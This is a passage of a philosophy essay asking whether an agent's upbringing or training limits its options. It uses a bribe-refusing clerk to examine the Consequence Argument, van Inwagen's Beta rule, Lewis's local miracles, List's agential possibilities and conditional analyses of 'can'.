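# Does the Causal History of an Agent's Dispositions Limit What It Can Do?

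## The question and the distinctions it needs

When people deliberate, they assume that more than one course of action is open to them, and when they regret a choice, they assume that they could have made a different one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) describes the belief in free will behind these assumptions as so deep-seated that people can hardly take seriously the possibility that it is false. Yet every agent's tendencies come from genes, parents, schooling and habit or, for an AI system, from training. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether these causes also reduce the courses of action open to the agent.

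A clerk works in a town's permit office. Her parents raised her to be scrupulously honest; when she was seven, her father walked her back to a shop because the owner had given her too much change. One morning a contractor who wants to jump the queue pushes an envelope of cash across her desk. Nobody else is in the room, but she pushes it back. Could she have taken the money?

It can seem obvious that she could, because the envelope lay within reach and there is nothing wrong with her arm, and also that she couldn't, because anyone who knows her would have bet on the outcome. These answers may not conflict, since "could" need not mean the same thing in both.

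### Options, dispositions and abilities

An option is a course of action open to an agent in a particular situation, whether or not the agent takes it. Declining the money was an option for the clerk, and the dispute is about whether taking it was also an option.

The philosopher John Maier has built a theory of agency on options. Kikkert and Vetter (2024), in *‘Options and Agency’ by John T. Maier*, set out the two principles that govern options in that theory. The Performance Principle says that if an agent did something, doing it was an option for her. The Possibility Principle says that if doing something is an option for her, then it is possible that she does it. In the clerk's case, the Performance Principle establishes that declining the envelope was an option, but not whether taking it was. Under the Possibility Principle, someone could prove that she lacked the option of taking it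 by showing that her taking it was impossible. Showing that it was possible would not prove that she had the option, because many things are possible without being options. For example, having the option of hitting a dartboard does not give a player the option of hitting some exact point on it, though a dart that hits the board will land on one.

Kikkert and Vetter object that these pieces fit together badly. The Performance Principle implies that hitting the exact point the dart struck was an option, even though the thrower had no control over it and no reason to deliberate about it. This is a fair objection to the theory, but it matters little here because people have more than enough control over their hands to pick up an envelope.

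A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. The clerk is disposed to refuse bribes, and she keeps that disposition while she sleeps and in years when nobody offers her one, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. But a disposition does not guarantee the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the case of a crystal glass stuffed with packing foam, which is still disposed to break when struck but would not break. We can therefore infer from the clerk's honesty that she tends to refuse bribes, but whether we can also infer that she was unable to take one is a further question.

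Two kinds of ability matter here. A general ability is the competence to do a kind of thing, which an agent keeps even when it is asleep or has no chance to use it. A specific ability is that competence together with the opportunity to use it here and now. The encyclopedia's example is a trained tennis player. She has the general ability to serve even when she is miles from a court and has no racquet. When she is standing at the service line with a racquet and ball, she also has the specific ability, so serving is an option for her.

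The clerk has the general ability to take an envelope, since she takes them from couriers all day. She also had the opportunity, if opportunity means free hands and cash on the desk. But her own honesty may have been an obstacle to taking the money, whereas the tennis player at the line faces no obstacle to serving. If only outside obstacles count, the clerk had the specific ability to take the bribe. If features of her mind can count as well, her case is unsettled, and we need a rule for distinguishing a firm character from a disabling phobia.

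The fact that she declined the bribe does not imply that she was unable to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's original 2010 text of the same entry recounts Aristotle's quarrel with the Megarians, who held that something is capable of acting only while it is acting, so that a builder at rest cannot build. Aristotle thought the consequences absurd. People also seem to have abilities they never use. Any speaker of a language, for example, could utter some sentence that she never does. So even if she refused every bribe she was ever offered, she may have been able to take each of them.

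### Determinism and the chain behind the act

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together permit only one future. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) quote Peter van Inwagen's version, on which there is at any instant "exactly one physically possible future". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* defines determinism using a proposition P, which describes the entire universe at some past moment, say 100 million years ago, and a proposition L, which states all the laws of nature. If determinism is true, P and L together entail everything that happens afterwards, including that the clerk pushes the envelope back.

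People often confuse determinism with predictability and with what computer scientists mean by "deterministic". Her friends' confidence that she would refuse is a prediction, and a system can be predictable in practice even if determinism is false. A system can also follow deterministic laws that nobody is clever enough to use to predict it. Computer scientists call an algorithm deterministic if the same input always yields the same output. Maier points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will* that a chatbot that answers the same question differently on two occasions is not deterministic in this sense, though the physical world it runs in may still permit only one future.

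Nobody knows whether determinism is true. Quantum mechanics has deterministic and indeterministic interpretations, and even if chance is real among particles, it might have negligible effects at the scale of people and desks, a position the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "near determinism". Compatibilists hold that an agent could be free even if determinism were true, which incompatibilists deny.

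The clerk's hand moves because she has decided to decline the envelope. She decides to decline because she recognizes it as a bribe and is disposed to refuse bribes. She has that disposition because of her temperament and a childhood full of episodes like the one in the shop. Her father behaved as he did in the shop because of his own childhood, and the chain continues back through people she never met to conditions that existed before there were people. An *ancestrally determining condition* is an earlier condition that, given the laws, suffices for an agent's disposition or act through a chain of causes like this one. It is "ancestral" because the chain can have any number of steps, as in a family tree.

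"The causal history of an agent's dispositions" is a description, not a standard term. Philosophers usually refer to "the remote past" when they argue about determinism, an agent's "history" when they ask how she acquired her values, and the "source" of an act when they ask whose act it really is.

The word "suffices" makes the definition hard to meet. The clerk's upbringing alone did not suffice for her pushing back the envelope, if only because the contractor might have stayed at home. A sufficient condition would have to include much more, perhaps the whole state of the world at some earlier time. The paper *Foreknowledge and Free Will Revisited* (2026) faces the same difficulty. It defines freedom in terms of determination by the entire earlier history accessible to the event. Its argument then assumes that the sufficient conditions become complete at a single event, though it grants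 that picking out such events may depend on how finely one models the causes. In the clerk's case, the conditions might have been complete when she was seven, when she took the job, or only when the contractor reached into his jacket. If they were complete only then, her childhood was just part of a determining condition.

Most of what people have in mind when they talk about upbringing is weaker still. A condition can make an act likelier without sufficing for it. Suppose we could find a hundred clerks with childhoods as alike as childhoods get, put each of them in front of the same envelope, and see ninety-six refuse. The four who pocket the money show that this kind of childhood does not suffice for refusal. (They don't refute determinism, since they may differ from the others in some way nobody recorded.)

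The difference between sufficing for an outcome and making it likely grows as the causal chain gets longer. If the grandparents' circumstances suffice for the parents' behaviour, and that behaviour suffices for the child's refusal, then the grandparents' circumstances suffice for the refusal, and adding more sufficient links would not change this. But if a particular childhood produces the honest disposition nine times in ten, and the disposition leads to refusal nine times in ten, then the childhood leads to refusal by this route only about eight times in ten (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), and each further uncertain link lowers the figure again.

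Two lines of thought that sound alike therefore need quite different support. "She was brought up that way" is ordinarily a claim about how likely the clerk is to act in a certain way. "The past and the laws left only one future" is a claim that earlier conditions were sufficient for everything that followed, whatever her upbringing. If this removes the clerk's option of taking the bribe, it also removes a crook's option of refusing one and everyone's option of having had tea this morning instead of coffee.

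### Three claims about what history does

An agent has sourcehood when her act comes from her in the way that makes it her own. This differs from having options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), an act can be up to an agent because she was able to choose otherwise or because she was its source, and many philosophers think that free will requires both. Older definitions mentioned only the ability to do otherwise. *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* recalls that students in the 1960s learned that to do something freely is to do it when one could have done otherwise. Sekatskaya (2024), in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, distinguishes leeway incompatibilists, who think determinism destroys free will by excluding alternatives, from source incompatibilists, who think it does so by preventing the agent from being the ultimate source of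 what she does. Some philosophers hold both views.

How much sourcehood should we require? Aristotle held that people are responsible for their characters because their earlier choices helped to form them. The clerk may have made herself more honest at nineteen by returning a wallet she badly wanted to keep. But she already had a character at nineteen, and we can ask whether she was responsible for that one too. The philosopher Galen Strawson argues that this regress has no end. To be truly responsible for how she is, the clerk would have to have chosen, for reasons, to be that way, and before that to have chosen to be someone whom those reasons move, and so on. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) concludes that we should require less, because nobody has free will if it needs control over one's entire causal pre-history. Alfred Mele and Timothy O'Connor reply instead that responsibility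 comes in degrees and grows as a person's own choices make up more of her past. This fits the clerk well, and it means that history can weaken sourcehood without abolishing it.

With these terms in hand, "she could never have taken it" can mean at least three things:

- History removes the option. Given how she came to be as she is, taking the money was not open to her.
- History leaves the option but makes it one she will not take. She could have taken the money, and her upbringing explains why she didn't.
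- History leaves the option but weakens sourcehood. She could have taken the money, yet the refusal is partly her parents' doing and to that extent less her own.

These are easy to confuse. A perfect record of refusals is good evidence that she won't take bribes, but it doesn't by itself show that she can't, though people readily take it that way. Similarly, a story about domineering parents may make her honesty seem not to be her own, but it doesn't by itself show that she had no choice, as some people conclude.

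These differences matter for blame. Suppose the clerk has a colleague who grew up in a house where everyone took bribes, and who takes this one. If his history removed the option of refusing, he has a strong excuse, because many people accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what he is unable to do. Harry Frankfurt and others deny that blame requires alternatives, so the excuse can be challenged. If his history only made refusal unlikely, he could have refused and is still to blame, perhaps with some allowance for how hard refusing would have been. If it weakened sourcehood, some of the blame may belong to the people who shaped him, even though he could have refused.

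*The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) separates several versions of the principle that ought implies can. One requires only that the agent can guarantee the prescribed result through one of her choices, so it allows duties that she cannot help fulfilling. A stricter version requires that she be able to violate the duty. Oddly, the stricter version implies that if the honest clerk could not have taken the money, she had no duty to refuse it.

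According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will, an agent deserves praise for going beyond what others can reasonably expect of her. An employer can reasonably expect a clerk to refuse bribes, but her refusal might go beyond that if she is three months behind on the rent and the contractor has threatened to get her fired. If taking the money was still not open to her, it is doubtful that she deserves praise for refusing it. We may still call her honest, since some philosophers hold that judgements about virtues and vices don't depend on the freedom to do otherwise. If taking the money was open to her and her upbringing made her sure to refuse it, she can still deserve praise, though her parents may deserve a share if her honesty is largely due to them.

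Consent works similarly. Suppose the office asks her to sign a form that lets auditors inspect her bank account, and she signs, as anyone who knew her would have predicted. If she could not have refused, her signature is worth little as consent. If she could have refused but was never going to, her consent is good; if it weren't, no one with firm convictions could consent to anything. The case is harder when her sourcehood is weakened. If someone had spent years instilling that readiness in her to get the signature, we might distrust it even though she could have said no. *Can AI systems have free will?* bases the ordinary distinction on conditions at the time of signing: a competent adult in normal circumstances presumably has free will in signing a contract, and someone who acts from compulsion or while drunk does not.

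### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Formal arguments, such as the Consequence Argument from the fixity of the past and the laws, show which premises a person must reject to maintain that she has options, but they can't show that the premises are true. Analyses of "can" help work out which of the claims above a speaker has made, and whether honesty can count as an obstacle. Decision theory requires a list of options to rank, so it bears on which acts a deliberating agent must count as options. But Maier warns that such a model may be useful even for a thing that has no real options, such as a drone.

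Invented cases, including manipulation cases, let a philosopher keep the clerk's present psychology the same and vary only how she acquired it. They produce a judgement about the case, and surveys can measure how many people share that judgement but not whether it is right. Records of real people show how much upbringing, illness or addiction changes the likelihood of an act. However many people with a certain kind of history act the same way, such records can't quite show that the history is sufficient for the act, though a single exception can show that it isn't.

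Philosophers who study trained AI systems ask whether concepts made for people fit agents with a very different kind of past. Researchers can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times, or train another copy differently and compare the two, which nobody can do with a clerk. They can measure capability (what a model would reliably succeed at if someone directed it at the task) separately from propensity (how likely it is to do something in given circumstances). By the Performance Principle, a single run in which the model takes the bribe shows that taking it was an option in that run, while a thousand refusals show only that it rarely or never takes bribes.

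## Formal arguments from a fixed past

Suppose determinism is true. The clerk cannot change the laws of nature or what happened before she was born. If the past and the laws together entail that she pushes the envelope back, it is hard to see how she could have taken it. Philosophers call this reasoning the Consequence Argument. Van Inwagen gave an early version in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975) and three versions in his book *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). Most of the later discussion concerns the third version in the book, which is a formal proof.

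### The argument line by line

The proof uses an operator N, where "Np" means "p and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p". N applies to "the sun is bigger than the moon", which is true and was never up to anyone, but not to "the permit office opens at nine", because someone chose the opening hours.

Two rules govern the operator:

- Alpha: if p is logically necessary (written □p), infer Np. Nobody has a choice about whether triangles have three sides.
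- Beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq. If nobody had a choice about whether an earthquake struck the town, or about whether the ground would shake if one did, then nobody had a choice about whether the ground shook.

The arrow is the logician's "if … then", which is false only when the first part is true and the second part is false. P and L are, as before, a complete description of the world at some past moment (here, one before there were human beings) and the laws of nature. Let Q be "the clerk pushes the envelope back". The proof then has seven lines:

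1. □((P & L) → Q). This follows from determinism.
2. □(P → (L → Q)). This is line 1 in another logical form.
3. N(P → (L → Q)). This follows from line 2 by Alpha.
4. NP. This is a premise: the past is fixed.
5. N(L → Q). This follows from lines 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL. This is a premise: the laws are fixed.
7. NQ. This follows from lines 5 and 6 by Beta.

So if determinism is true, the clerk had no choice about pushing the envelope back, and taking it was not an option for her. Anyone who thinks she had that option in a deterministic world must reject at least one of Alpha, Beta, the premise that the past is fixed, and the premise that the laws are fixed.

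Alpha has few critics, though Jack Spencer has proposed a counterexample to it. Beta is more controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* notes that even some incompatibilists appear to reject a principle like it. These philosophers require chance only in which thoughts come to mind during deliberation. Which thoughts come to mind is not up to the agent, but these philosophers allow those thoughts to determine a free decision.

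### Where the clerk's upbringing comes in

Her father and the shopkeeper do not appear in the proof's seven lines. If determinism is true, P and L entail both the walk back to the shop and the colour of the contractor's tie, but the proof uses neither fact.

We could bring her upbringing into the proof by replacing P with U, a description of her childhood. Line 1 would then be false, because her childhood alone did not suffice for the refusal. If we enlarged U to describe the entire world on the afternoon when she was seven, determinism would make line 1 true, but line 4 would be in doubt. N requires that no one ever had a choice, and her father presumably had a choice about whether to walk her back. To show that he had none, we would need to run the same proof on him from an earlier state of the world, and then on his parents. Choosing a P from before there were people avoids this. The proof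 therefore needs only some past state that sufficed for the refusal and that nobody had a choice about.

A different use of Beta does involve the clerk's character. Let D be "the clerk is thoroughly honest and recognizes the envelope as a bribe". If nobody had a choice about D at that moment, and nobody had a choice about whether D would lead to her refusal, then by Beta nobody had a choice about the refusal. This argument has no premise about the remote past and doesn't assume determinism. In *When the Will is Free*, Fischer and Ravizza discuss van Inwagen's claim that Beta implies people have much less freedom than they suppose, even if determinism is false.

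The weak premise is that nobody had a choice about whether D would lead to refusal. An honest disposition does not guarantee an honest act. If the clerk was able to act out of character that morning, she had a choice about whether her honesty would lead her to refuse. To defend the premise, we would have to show that she was unable to act out of character, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

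### The coin nobody tossed

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson published a counterexample to Beta. Hausmann explains in *How to Make Beta Better* (2025) that they began by deriving another rule from Alpha and Beta. It is a logical truth that if p, then if q, then p and q. By Alpha, nobody has a choice about that. Now suppose that nobody has a choice about p and nobody has a choice about q. By Beta, nobody has a choice about whether, if q, then p and q. By Beta again, nobody has a choice about whether p and q are both true. Anyone who accepts Alpha and Beta must therefore accept *agglomeration*, the rule that Np and Nq together imply N(p & q).

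Suppose that the clerk has a coin in her drawer and never tosses it, though she could have. Let p be "the coin does not land heads" and q be "the coin does not land tails". Both are true. Nobody could have chosen to make the coin land heads, so Np is true, and nobody could have chosen to make it land tails, so Nq is true. But the clerk did have a choice about whether p and q were both true, because if she had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads or tails. N(p & q) is therefore false, and agglomeration fails. Since Alpha looks secure, Beta must be invalid.

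*Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) argues that the counterexample succeeds only on a certain reading of "no choice about", and only if we deny the principle of conditional excluded middle. On that principle, either the coin would have landed heads if the clerk had tossed it, or it would not have. If it would have landed heads, the clerk was able to do something that would have made p false, and it is no longer clear that she had no choice about p.

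Van Inwagen responded to the coin case by changing the operator. He now calls a truth *untouchable* if no human being has ever been able to act in such a way that, if they had, that truth might have been false. The word "might" blocks the counterexample because the clerk was able to toss the coin, and if she had, it might have landed heads and it might have landed tails. So neither "the coin does not land heads" nor "the coin does not land tails" is untouchable.

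Van Inwagen accepts that Beta is valid for the new operator, but with less confidence than he once had in the original rule. Hausmann thinks van Inwagen should be more confident, because the revised rule follows from standard principles about "if … would" sentences. He builds on an equivalent definition by Michael Huemer, on which a truth is untouchable if, for anything anyone is able to do, it would still be true if they did it. David Widerker had proposed a simpler rule than Beta: if p is untouchable and p entails q, then q is untouchable. Alexander Pruss argued that this rule is valid on Huemer's definition.

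In the clerk's case, the premise is that P and L would both still have been true if she had done any of the things she was able to do. P and L entail that she pushes the envelope back. So if she had done any of the things she was able to do, she would still have pushed it back. Therefore, she was not able to take it.

Hausmann admits that the definition departs from ordinary speech. If being able to falsify a proposition means being able to do something such that the proposition might then be false, a barber who shaves himself is able to falsify "2 + 2 = 5", since it is false while he shaves. This does not harm the argument, which concerns only true propositions. A more serious problem is that the repair makes the premises harder to accept. Many people will grant that the clerk has no choice about the laws of nature, but they may be less ready to grant that she was never able to do anything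 such that, if she had done it, the laws might have been different. Hausmann defends the validity of the rule but leaves open whether these premises are true.

Van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, gives a version that doesn't use Beta. It concerns possible worlds, which are complete ways that everything could have been. A world is a *might-world* if it might have been actual had someone done something they were able to do. Van Inwagen assumes that every might-world has the same laws as the actual world and shares at least one momentary state with it. If determinism is true, only the actual world meets both conditions. If the clerk was able to take the envelope, then some world in which she takes it is a might-world, so it must be the actual world. But in the actual world she pushes the envelope back, so if determinism is true, she was not able to take it.

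Van Inwagen calls the two assumptions substantive metaphysical theses and doesn't expect to persuade people who reject the one about the past. He supports that assumption with a line from Carl Ginet: "Our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past." This fits how people deliberate. When the clerk considers whether to take the money, she treats her childhood as already settled.

### Letting the laws or the past vary

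David Lewis replied in 1981 to van Inwagen's first version, which is about what an agent "could have rendered false". *van Inwagen on Free Will* sets out the main steps of that version for an agent, J, who does not raise his hand. Applied to the clerk, the steps are as follows. If she could have rendered it false that she pushed the envelope back, she could have rendered false the conjunction of the past state and the laws. If she could have rendered that conjunction false, she could have rendered the laws false. But she could not have rendered the laws false.

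Lewis argued that "could have rendered the laws false" has a weak sense and a strong sense. In the weak sense, an agent was able to do something such that, if she had done it, some actual law would not have held. In the strong sense, she was able to do something that would itself have broken a law or caused a breach of one, as throwing a ball faster than light would. Lewis held that people have only the weak ability. He therefore rejected the claim that she could not have rendered the laws false if it is read in the weak sense, and if the argument is read in the strong sense, he rejected the inference from her being able to render the conjunction of the past and the laws false to her being able to render the laws false.

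According to Lewis, if she had taken the envelope, the world would have run exactly as it did until shortly before her decision. Then some small event that the actual laws exclude would have occurred, perhaps the firing of a few extra neurons. She would have decided to take the money, and her hand would have moved in the ordinary way. Philosophers call the small event a local miracle. Since it comes before her decision, she neither performs it nor causes it.

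This reply faces objections. Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, observe that the actual laws seem to limit which alternatives are really available to us, even if the laws would have been different had we acted differently. They add that Lewis also has to give up a strictly fixed past, since on his account the past would have differed slightly just before the act. *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited* defends Lewis against van Inwagen's charge that free action in a deterministic world requires the ability to perform miracles, but argues that, given his view of laws, Lewis cannot rule out that people have this ability. The proposed remedy is a broadly conditional account of abilities, on which what the clerk can do depends on what she would do if she chose or tried. Incompatibilists tend to reject such accounts.

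Other compatibilists keep the laws fixed and let the past vary. They argue that if the clerk had taken the envelope, the past would have been different all the way back, not that she could change the past once it had happened. The drawback is that her options no longer depend only on what she could do given the actual past. Most people assume that what has already happened limits what they can do now, and these compatibilists must explain why this is wrong, or why it doesn't apply to the microscopic details of the remote past.

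Both replies can leave the clerk's childhood unchanged. A local miracle would come decades after the walk to the shop. A different remote past might vary only in the positions of some particles, with no effect that anyone noticed until the contractor arrived. Compatibilists have to vary something in the world's history or its laws, but they can still hold that she could have taken the money even with the same father and the same scruples.

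### Maier's options

Maier treats options as primitive, meaning that he uses them to explain other notions, such as ability, without defining them. He thinks every attempt to define them has failed, and that people understand them well enough from making choices. On his view, to have free agency is to have options that one doesn't take.

Maier accepts only two principles about options, both from the clerk's case: whatever an agent does was an option for her, and whatever is an option for her is possible. He argues that incompatibilists need a further premise, which he calls Inheritance. As Kikkert and Vetter report it, Inheritance is roughly the claim that if determinism is true and an agent has an option she doesn't take, she can render the past or the laws false. Neither of Maier's principles implies Inheritance.

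He also argues that Inheritance is false. Generalizing from the dartboard example, he claims that an agent can have an option without having the option of everything that taking it would involve. The clerk could therefore have had the option of taking the envelope, even though taking it would have required a different past or different laws and she had no option of making either different.

The example supports this conclusion less well than it may seem to, because van Inwagen also holds that abilities are coarse. He too describes a dart player who can hit the target but not the bull's-eye. His argument from might-worlds allows for this. It assumes only that any world that might have resulted from an agent's taking an envelope would have the actual laws and share a past state with the actual world. It doesn't assume that an agent who can take the envelope can thereby choose a past. To resist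 the argument, Maier must also deny its assumption about these worlds, which commits him, much like Lewis and the other compatibilists, to varying the past or the laws.

Maier's principle that options must be possible raises a similar problem. If "possible" means possible given the actual past and laws, then in a deterministic world the clerk had no option of taking the envelope, which settles the dispute in the incompatibilist's favor. The principle is neutral only if it concerns some broader kind of possibility. Maier recognizes that this is the point in dispute. He writes in a 2015 paper, quoted in Cyr's *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?*, that compatibilists think an act can be an option even though the past and the laws exclude it, and that incompatibilists deny this.

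Kikkert and Vetter object that the Performance Principle makes hitting the exact point an option after all. This objection also matters more here than it did in the permit office case. If options can be this fine, the claim that they are coarse is a weak reason for rejecting Inheritance. Kikkert and Vetter add that Maier dismisses some candidates for further principles but doesn't prove that there are none. An incompatibilist may yet find one that could replace Inheritance.

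If determinism ruled out options, it might also rule out general abilities. Maier defines a general ability as having the option of doing something in a suitable proportion of similar circumstances. He therefore doubts *semicompatibilism*, the view of John Martin Fischer and others that people can be responsible in a deterministic world even if they can never do otherwise. Semicompatibilists base responsibility on an agent's capacity to respond to reasons, and Maier thinks that such capacities consist of options and so cannot exist without them. Cyr replies that "option" is ambiguous, and that semicompatibilists can accept Maier's account of abilities without any damaging instability in their position. If Cyr is right, the Consequence Argument could show that the clerk had no option of taking the money, and she could still be responsible for refusing it.

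### One physical future and several agential ones

Christian List agrees with incompatibilists that agents need real alternatives. In *Agential possibilities* (2023), he suggests that determinism threatens agency as well as free will, because an agent settles matters that were open before she chose, and if only one future were possible, she would have nothing to settle. But he thinks agents can have alternatives in a world whose physics is deterministic.

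List's reason is that determinism concerns physical states, whereas "she could have taken the envelope" concerns an agent. He assumes that any difference in an agent's psychological state requires a physical difference, but many different physical states can give rise to the same psychological state. For example, countless arrangements of particles would fit a psychologist's description of the clerk's beliefs, aims, character and situation.

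Cyr and Gilley give a simplified version of his model. The table applies it to one minute at the clerk's desk.

| History | Physical state at 9:00 | Agential state at 9:00 | Physical state at 9:01 | Agential state at 9:01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | P₁ | A: she considers the envelope | P₂ | B: she pushes it back |
| Alternative | P₁* | A: she considers the envelope | P₂* | B*: she takes it |

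At the physical level, P₁ can lead only to P₂ and P₁* only to P₂*, but at the level of the agent, the same state A leads to refusal in one history and acceptance in the other. List concludes that more than one course of action was possible for her, and that the Consequence Argument fails because it mixes the two levels.

Her upbringing can matter in this model, although it could not in the seven-line proof. State A can include her whole psychology, including her scruples and memories. If every physical state that could give rise to A would lead her to refuse the money, there would be no fork at the level of the agent either, and taking it would not have been an option. A colleague with weaker scruples might still have had a fork. It would be hard to find out which of them had one, because even clerks with similar childhoods who act differently may have been in different psychological states.

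Cyr and Gilley object that only P₁ actually obtained. Given P₁ and the laws, the clerk was going to push the envelope back. The alternative history shows only what would have happened if the particles had been arranged differently at nine o'clock. To count B* as a genuine option, List has to let the physical past or the laws vary. But then he has returned to the older compatibilist replies without explaining why we may let the past or the laws vary.

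They compare the clerk to someone playing a simple video game. The screen seems to allow two continuations, and different strings of code could have produced it, but the code actually running leads to only one. A player who learned this would conclude that she had no real alternative, even if nobody could have told from the screen which continuation was coming.

List calls it a category mistake to include physical facts in claims about what an agent has a choice about. Cyr and Gilley reply that such claims make sense. Someone may well have a choice about whether an electron is in a particle collider, because she can press a button that puts one there. We can also run the Consequence Argument entirely on physical states. If nobody had a choice about P₂, and P₂ guarantees that the clerk pushes the envelope back, then nobody had a choice about the clerk's doing so.

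List argues in his defence that human sciences such as economics and psychology have to explain behaviour by describing agents who choose among several possible actions. If the best theories of a subject require something, he argues, we have good reason to think it is real, as we do with quarks. Cyr and Gilley reply that these sciences require only possibilities that are open as far as anyone knows. List has considered that reading and finds it more complicated than taking the theories literally.

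Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, accepts that the model shows how a higher level can branch while the level beneath it does not. He objects that List's alternatives may be the wrong kind for the traditional dispute. Decision theory can explain why a clerk with certain aims turns down a bribe, but it isn't meant to settle whether we may blame a colleague who accepts one. This objection bears more on blame than on options. On options, Cyr and Gilley seem to me to have the stronger argument if we hold the physical past fixed, though List could reply that we shouldn't hold it fixed when we ask what a person can do.

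List's model is also open to an objection he raises against others. He points out that random events in the brain would not give people the forks they need, because an agent must be able to choose between the branches. In his model, whether the clerk refuses or accepts depends on whether her state at nine o'clock is P₁ or P₁*, and she has no control over that.

Ned Markosian argues that Beta fails when agents themselves are causes. He thinks that if the clerk, and not just the events inside her, causes the refusal, it is partly up to her even if the past determined it. Cyr and Gilley reply that with the past and the laws fixed, refusing is still the only thing she can do. Markosian's proposal may help explain how the refusal is her own, but it doesn't give her the option of taking the money.

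### What the argument would show if it were sound

If the Consequence Argument is sound, no agent in a deterministic world ever has an option that she doesn't take. The clerk had no option of taking the bribe, and her colleague from the bribe-taking household had no option of refusing it. The proof uses the same P and L for both of them, and only Q changes. It also applies when Q describes what a trained AI system did, and the system's training plays no more of a role in it than the clerk's childhood plays in the proof about her.

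This makes the argument a poor defence for the colleague in particular. If his lawyer argues that he had no duty to refuse because he could not have refused, the same reasoning implies that nobody in a deterministic world has ever failed in a duty, including an official with a happy childhood who took a bribe to buy a boat. It also implies that a judge who convicts the colleague could not have acquitted him. If determinism is false, the argument does not help the colleague, however bad his childhood was.

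To show that the colleague's upbringing took away an option he would have had with a better upbringing, the lawyer would need a premise about what it did to him. He might claim, for instance, that it left the colleague unable to see a bribe as wrong, or unable to act on the thought that it was. Whether the colleague could still have refused would then depend on what mental capacities a person must have to count as able to refuse.

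## What "can" means when a disposition stands in the way

Suppose the colleague's lawyer tells the court that his client could not have refused the bribe. The prosecutor answers that refusing was easy, because the client only had to leave the envelope on the desk. Both lawyers accept that he was physically able to do so, and they may agree about his childhood, but they disagree about whether something in a person's mind can make him unable to do what his body could easily do. The answer depends on what "can" means, and philosophers have proposed three main kinds of analysis.

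### If she had chosen to

G. E. Moore in 1912 and A. J. Ayer in 1954 defended the simplest account of "can", the *conditional analysis*. On this analysis, an agent can do something if and only if she would do it if she chose to. Other versions replace "chose" with "tried", "wanted" or "intended". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the idea to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that this kind of liberty belongs to everyone who is not "a prisoner and in chains".

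If the clerk had chosen to take the envelope, her fingers would have closed on it. So she was able to take it, however strictly her parents raised her. If the contractor had locked the envelope in a glass case, she would have failed even if she had chosen to take it, so the analysis correctly implies that she would have been unable to. Determinism doesn't threaten abilities of this kind. Whittle (2010) explains in *Dispositional Abilities* that we find out what an agent is able to do by considering possible situations where she chooses differently, so it doesn't matter that the past led her to choose as she did.

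In 1968 Keith Lehrer published the best-known counterexample to the conditional analysis. He imagines being offered a bowl of candy that contains small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. The aversion keeps him from choosing to take one, and he is utterly unable to touch one. But he would have taken one if he had chosen to, so the conditional analysis implies that he is able to.

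Schlosser discusses two similar cases in *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended*. Alan is so terrified of spiders that he could not even try to lift one, though he would succeed if he tried. Betty is in a coma and cannot eat her breakfast, but she would eat it if she chose to, because she could choose to only if she were awake. In all of these cases, the analysis covers what would follow a choice but not whether the agent can make it.

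A defender could reply that the analysis covers only freedom from outside obstacles, and that psychological ability needs a separate theory. But according to the encyclopedia, our ordinary notion of ability includes both. The reply would not help the lawyer anyway, because no outside obstacle kept his client from refusing.

Requiring that the agent also be able to choose the act leads to a regress if we analyse that ability in the same way. The clerk is able to choose to take the money if she would choose to take it were she to choose to make that choice, and we then have to ask whether she is able to make this further choice. Donald Davidson tried to avoid the regress by replacing the choice with beliefs and desires that would make the act reasonable. His proposal doesn't help with the red candy, because the man's aversion also prevents him from having the desire.

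Christopher Peacocke added a different condition, that the agent's trying must be a "close" possibility, meaning that we can't reasonably rely on it not happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2010 text responds with the example of a man whose aversion to the candy comes and goes unpredictably. He cannot touch the candy while the aversion lasts, but it could easily have lifted, so his trying to take some was a close possibility.

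The analysis can also wrongly imply that someone lacks an ability. J. L. Austin's example was a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and missed, so it is false that she would have holed the putt if she had tried. Yet most people would say she could have holed it.

Schlosser responds by dropping the claim that the conditional is necessary for ability and offering conditions that are only sufficient. An agent is able to do something if it is in her repertoire, if she would do it because she intended to, and if she is able to intend it. She is able to intend it if forming that intention is in her repertoire and there is a pattern of similar situations in which she has a reason to do the thing and intends to do it for that reason. The pattern must make minimal sense. For example, someone who would refuse to vote for a candidate who took bribes from three companies should also refuse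 if the candidate took bribes from four.

Alan doesn't meet these conditions, because intending to lift a spider is not in his repertoire. The clerk might meet them. Perhaps she would take the contractor's money to pay for her child's operation, and would also take it if the operation were more urgent. If so, and if forming that intention was in her repertoire at the desk, she was able to take the money that morning, and her upbringing only made her need a better reason. If she would have refused the money even for the operation, Schlosser's account doesn't settle whether she was able to take it, because someone who fails a sufficient condition may still have the ability. The account gives the right answer about Alan only because we are told that he cannot form the intention, and we are told nothing like that about the clerk.

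Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of ‘Can’*, repair the conditional analysis by limiting what may vary. To find out whether someone could have acted differently, they consider situations in which some of her desires differ but the relevant surroundings and her *personality frame* stay the same. The frame includes her skills, her powers of reasoning, her stable character traits, basic desires such as the desire to live, and desires about which desires to act on. It also includes phobias and other irresistible impulses, so the man with a phobia of red candy cannot take it. Someone with a robber's gun to his head cannot keep his wallet either, because he would have to stop valuing his life above his money.

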